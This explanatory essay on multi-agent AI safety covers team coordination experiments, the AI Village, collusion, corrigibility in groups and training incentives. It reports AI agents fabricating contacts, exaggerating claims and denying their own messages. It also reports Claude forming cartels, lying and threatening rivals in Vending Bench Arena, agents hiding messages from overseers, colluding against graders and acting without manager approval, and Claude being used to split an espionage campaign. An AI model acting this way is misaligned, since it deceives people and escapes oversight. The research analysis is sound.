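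The clinic tested whether agents could combine facts from different callers. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone a routine test. His daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he started an antibiotic the night before. The two drugs interact, so he needs the test today. When facts were split between callers like this, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded with 57 percent of urgent patients, compared with 93 percent for the coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap was four percentage points.

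Having the facts was not enough for Opus 5. Among the patients with scattered facts whom its teams failed to book in time, some agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80 percent of cases. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams also did worse with a message channel, succeeding 70 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent without one in the same episodes. Agents without the channel could still leave notes on patients' records.

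Direct instructions helped most in the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to find an urgent patient a place that day, to act on news from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator's in both cases. These results show that a team's failures can be repaired. They don't show that a team is better than one agent, because the coordinator again didn't receive the instructions.

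Group orders failed for a more mechanical reason: messages reached the ordering agent only between its turns, so it often ordered before a special request arrived. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease has left a note asking colleagues not to spend the shared budget on expensive certified food for him, because two gluten-free side dishes will do. Somebody sent this request to the ordering agent in 94 to 99 percent of completed episodes, but the agent received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent.

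The researchers reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed. With no change, Opus 5 honoured the request in 46 percent of them, which shows how much the results vary by chance. Letting only a designated leader place the order gave almost the same result, 47 percent. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73 percent. House rules against ordering early or changing other people's items also helped in new episodes, but the teams still scored well below the coordinator and often broke the rules.

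The coordinator sees every request, an advantage that may be unavailable in practice. People who work for rival firms, or who want to keep their medical details private, may not be willing to share an agent. The clinic scenarios also favoured the coordinator, because the researchers selected ones in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80 percent success during development. They did this so that failures would reflect poor coordination instead of an impossible task. This makes sense for a diagnostic test, but it means the size of the gap doesn't predict how much worse separate agents would do in a real clinic.

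The researchers are releasing 74 of the scenarios, from every setting except the merge queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each scenario once with every arrangement of agents takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens in total.

### Watching a mixed village

These experiments measured how trained models behaved in settings that researchers built, mostly in teams of copies of one model. They can't show how often the same failures occur elsewhere, or what in the models' training produced them. The agents may also agree too readily because they are copies, and a team of different models might catch more mistakes.

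The AI Village offers some evidence about mixed teams, though without controls. The research group AI Digest gives models from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and sets them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. The project began in April 2025 with four agents running for two hours a day. By 2026 it had 27 running for eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer.

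False beliefs spread between different models too. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that every other agent came to believe the list was real, and that the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Later, the agents were promoting a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits. The charity Heifer International politely turned them down, but they recorded its reply as a sign of interest. The claim grew as they repeated it, and they eventually told other organisations that Heifer was using the site to check more than 100 million people.

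Evidence didn't always correct such errors. During a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was one of them and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the message with its time stamp, but Sonnet kept denying it. By the end of the day, the group had begun to doubt its own records. The agents had a searchable history but often failed to use it. Some mistakes can also come from an agent's own memory rather than from trusting other agents. The Village's agents summarise their memories when these grow too long, and a summary can turn a guess into a settled fact.

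Sharing information sometimes helped. In a contest to win as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others that copied them scored more than they would have alone. In reruns without a shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they found.

Tekofsky describes these episodes as "existence proofs", which show that something can happen but not how often. Each model has only one continuing copy in the Village, so an odd habit may come from that copy's memories. Newer models made fewer of the early mistakes. When AI Digest gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent, the agent typically did about as well as the whole Village.

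## What social competence means for safety

Mythos 5 agents that fought over a shared machine nearly always made peace, and Claude agents selling the same product agreed on minimum prices. Both groups cooperated, but the sellers' cooperation hurt their customers. Social skill can therefore make agents safer or more dangerous, depending on who benefits from their cooperation and who is harmed by it.

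### The case for building social skill

An agent that understands what people want can help them better, as AssistanceZero did when it inferred from one broken block that the walls were too high. Agents that understand each other should also collide less often and get into fewer pointless fights. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI systems could also help people settle their own conflicts by searching more possible compromises, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators.

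Dafoe and colleagues use pandemics to show how much is at stake. Countries would all gain from sharing data on outbreaks and pooling medical supplies, but in a crisis each is under pressure to break its promises and keep supplies for itself. Better tools for making and keeping agreements to share could save many lives.

They propose that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm, and give three reasons. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. Gains in the ability to threaten or deceive tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, but gains in cooperation add up. And throughout history, larger cooperative groups have tended to prevail over smaller ones, from single cells forming organisms to tribes forming states.

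All three reasons have gaps. A side effect can be larger than the benefit that caused it. Gains in coercion cancel out only if everyone makes them at about the same time, so a company or country that gets skilled agents first could do a lot of damage. For destructive threats, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence and cite the restraint of countries with nuclear weapons, but a single failure of deterrence could be disastrous. The success of large groups shows that they were effective, not that they were good for their neighbours. Dafoe and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis and leave open when it holds.

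### Skills that work both ways

The same paper devotes a chapter to the downsides of cooperative skill. For example, cooperation can harm the people it leaves out. Reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals trade with strangers, and bidders who cooperate in an auction can cheat the seller.

Most of the skills involved in cooperation also help with coercion. Knowing what someone wants or fears is as useful to a blackmailer as to a helper. An agent that learns to communicate when interests conflict has to learn to be believed and to spot lies, and both abilities make it a better liar. A driver who can make a binding promise to keep moving can also make a binding threat not to swerve.

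Coercion is also hard to remove without losing some cooperation. A contract, for example, works because each party accepts a penalty for breaking it. Rivalry between groups often leads people to cooperate within them, so training agents in competing teams may teach them both to cooperate and to fight.

Dafoe and colleagues therefore look for skills that favour cooperation. Examples include messages that the listener is free to ignore, hardware that can verify what an agent observed, and contracts that bind every party instead of threats that one party makes alone. These would make it harder for one agent to exploit another, but they wouldn't protect outsiders. For example, sellers could use such a contract to fix prices.

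### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents into three types. One type, miscoordination, occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. To demonstrate it, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass, which tell drivers to move right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. Either rule works if all drivers follow it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

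Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. War and overfishing are examples. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of runs. Those models are now old, but agents that share a resource still have an incentive to take too much.

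Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28 percent where two stations competed and by 9 percent across all markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude, although it comes from prices rather than a recorded agreement.

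Reducing one of these failures can make another more likely. Two fishing boats deciding whether to leave enough fish to breed can face the same prisoner's dilemma as two petrol stations deciding whether to keep prices high, because the payoffs don't include what the stations' customers lose. An agent that has learned to reciprocate will sustain cooperation in both cases, so training that prevents overfishing could also support a cartel.

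Making agents tougher or more yielding also involves a trade-off. An agent that firmly resists exploitation may escalate a misunderstanding into conflict, while one that yields easily may go along with a group when it should refuse.

General improvements in AI won't necessarily help with all three. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse. In one experiment they describe, a model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer wouldn't notice it. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 percent of the time, and GPT-4 26 percent.

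*Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a technical fault that shared standards and better error handling can reduce, but attributes conflict and collusion to the agents' incentives. It argues that, under certain conditions, agents will inevitably drift towards conflict and collusion if they benefit from them, whatever their safety training. "Inevitably" is too strong, because training also affects what agents pursue. But where agents keep benefiting from harmful behaviour, training has to counteract a constant incentive, and changing that incentive may be more reliable.

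### Do safe agents make a safe group?

Aligning each AI agent with its own user doesn't resolve conflicts between users. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well but harms everyone else. If thousands of people have such an assistant, nobody can find a table.

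Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that many safety properties don't carry over from individuals to groups. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor or correct. It may also have a dangerous ability that none of its members has. In 2025, for example, hackers used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless separately, and other copies of Claude carried them out. A safeguard that examines such tasks one at a time can miss the purpose they serve together.

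The foundation cites *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) for the claim about correction. The paper is about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. In its example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, scrap it, or wait for the marketing manager to decide.

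The manager knows what each campaign would earn but sometimes chooses badly. If a campaign on its own is worth u, the manager approves it with probability

eᵘ/(eᵘ + 1)

which is about 73 percent when u is 1 and 27 percent when u is −1. An agent counts as corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from launching or scrapping. Suppose it believes that u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It is then corrigible when

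|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

where β measures how erratic the manager is. An uncertain agent has more to gain from the manager's knowledge, while a confident one mostly sees the risk of a mistake. If σ and β are both 1, as in the example, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If the other campaign is certain not to run, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48, so each agent passes the test for corrigibility when considered alone.

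If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the total is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table shows what each agent expects the firm to earn, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
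| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 now prefers to launch whether agent 2 launches or waits. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does best by launching too, so neither waits for the manager. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Both agents want the firm to do well, and neither is trying to preserve itself or deceive anyone.

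Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility does carry over when the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so the best option stays the same. This holds for any number of agents. But a small departure from this rule can break the result. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would wait if it were alone. If the other campaign is already running, the agent expects to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it launches.

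This example disproves the claim that corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, but it doesn't show how often they fail to. The agents choose at the same time, can't talk to each other and have fixed beliefs. Their preferences are finely balanced, with waiting only 0.01 better than launching when the other campaign is off. The problem also depends on the manager's mistakes, since the agents would never lose by waiting if they believed that the manager always chose the best option. Still, the example shows that testing agents separately can miss this problem, because each agent passed only because the other was switched off.

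*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concludes that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system, even when one organisation controls them all. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Its examples, such as agents that tacitly collude in an energy market, are scenarios constructed to identify risks, not observed events. Jones's experiments provide more direct evidence, since agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the whole system was safe.

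Adding more agents as checkers may not help much if they are copies of one another. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of dangerous changes to a program. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss the same change only 0.1 percent of the time. Three copies with the same blind spot would still miss 10 percent. Reid and colleagues note that one flaw can repeat across a population of copies, which has no close parallel in a human workforce. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family.

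Anderson also suspects that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent can often achieve a modest goal alone, so it has more reason to recruit others when its goal is ambitious. Anderson describes the evidence so far as mixed.

### What training with others may teach

Developers increasingly train agents to work in groups. Different training methods reward different habits, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these habits than for others.

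An agent can be trained to work as a subordinate to another agent that assigns it tasks. This could teach it to defer to other agents in general, even those with no authority over it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked separately cooperated in wrongdoing, some to the detriment of their own task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents as subordinates played an important part in their deference.

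That explanation is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing agents trained with and without this arrangement. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to pressure because their training made them agreeable. They may have picked up patterns of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing. Or training may have rewarded them for a group's success, which can make it worthwhile to sacrifice one member. The first two would apply even to a model that had never trained with other agents, so changing how developers train subordinates might not be enough.

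Anderson also expects this kind of training to affect how agents communicate. Agents with a limited number of words or turns have a reason to develop shorthand that people find hard to read. Reid and colleagues describe a similar tension between efficient communication and human oversight.

A second arrangement gives several agents the same task and rewards each according to how much it seems to have contributed. Anderson predicts that agents would then let others do the work, exaggerate their own part, or hide how they did something so that nobody else could take the credit. For example, a programmer agent could write code that only it understood, so that its teammates couldn't build on it. Anderson bases these predictions on the incentives and cites no experiment that tested them. The lazy agents in Sunehag and colleagues' work match them only partly, because those agents received a shared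 reward and gained nothing by claiming credit.

Competition could teach agents to exploit one another, and there is some direct evidence of this. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When the company left both out of the training of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. That result is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, but it doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed. The cartels also show that competitive training can lead to collusion as well as conflict.

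Anderson goes further and suggests that competition could make agents seek power over others or hold on to their goals when people try to correct them. An agent that learns to ignore a rival's attempts to distract it might also learn to ignore its owner. Nobody has yet shown that this happens, but a developer could test it by measuring how readily an agent accepts correction before and after competitive training.

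### Rewarding only approved cooperation

A natural response is to train agents to cooperate only when the people they work for have approved it. Unlike a general willingness to cooperate, this rule would distinguish the fishing boats from the petrol stations. Hammond and colleagues also suggest changing the training data to reduce tendencies such as vengefulness or treating every gain for someone else as a loss.

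But developers have to detect unapproved cooperation before they can penalize it. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 4 for doing a task alone and 10 for cooperating in a forbidden way, but nothing if a grader catches it. If the grader catches 70 percent of cases, forbidden cooperation is worth 3 on average, and the agent does better working alone. If the agent learns to hide well enough that the grader catches only half, forbidden cooperation is worth 5, so training rewards the agent for hiding it. Anderson makes this objection to simply adding another language model as a grader, and warns that agents may learn to collude against the grader.

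In the example, a grader could work if it still caught more than 60 percent of cases after the agents had learned to hide, because agents would still do better working alone. Developers can also reduce what agents gain from forbidden cooperation, for instance by ensuring that sharing answers doesn't raise anyone's score. Neither measure affects agents from other developers.

### Testing the group

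Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents together, both for their ability to cooperate and for dangerous behaviour that appears only in groups. The two driving models would each have passed a test on their own country's rules, and the problem appeared only when they were tested together. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent testing in the reports that developers publish about new models: some basic tests of Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena.

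One difficulty in testing groups of agents is the number of possible combinations. Twenty kinds of agent can form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, before anyone varies their instructions or tools. Testers therefore have to choose a small sample and may miss a dangerous combination.

Results can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents. Six months later, dozens of agents may be competing for the same places with new strategies. They recommend updating the tests regularly and checking whether an agent's own behaviour has drifted. Even a current test can reveal a group's harmful abilities but can't prove that it has none, especially if some of the agents have a reason to hide them.

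### Reputation and other institutions

If conflict and collusion come from incentives, as *Institutional AI* argues, institutions may help by changing those incentives. For example, a reputation system lets agents avoid those that have cheated others, so an agent that cheats loses future partners.

Reputation is only useful if an agent can't easily replace or invent it. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent could register many identities that recommend each other, or escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. A system that counts each agent as an independent witness would be easy to mislead, though having many agents isn't in itself fraud.

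Tying every identity to a verified person or organisation would make this harder. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Verified identities wouldn't solve two other problems that Reid and colleagues describe. Language models that summarise an agent's reputation tend to give too much weight to praise. Agents with good reputations also attract more business, which brings them more ratings and makes it hard for a better newcomer to compete.

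Other institutions can target a particular harm. Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that larger minimum steps between prices can make it harder for trading algorithms to collude, but studies of such remedies cover only a narrow range of markets. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too sharply. Reid and colleagues would like a similar emergency stop for agents, but agents can spread a failure across many platforms, and no single operator can halt them all.
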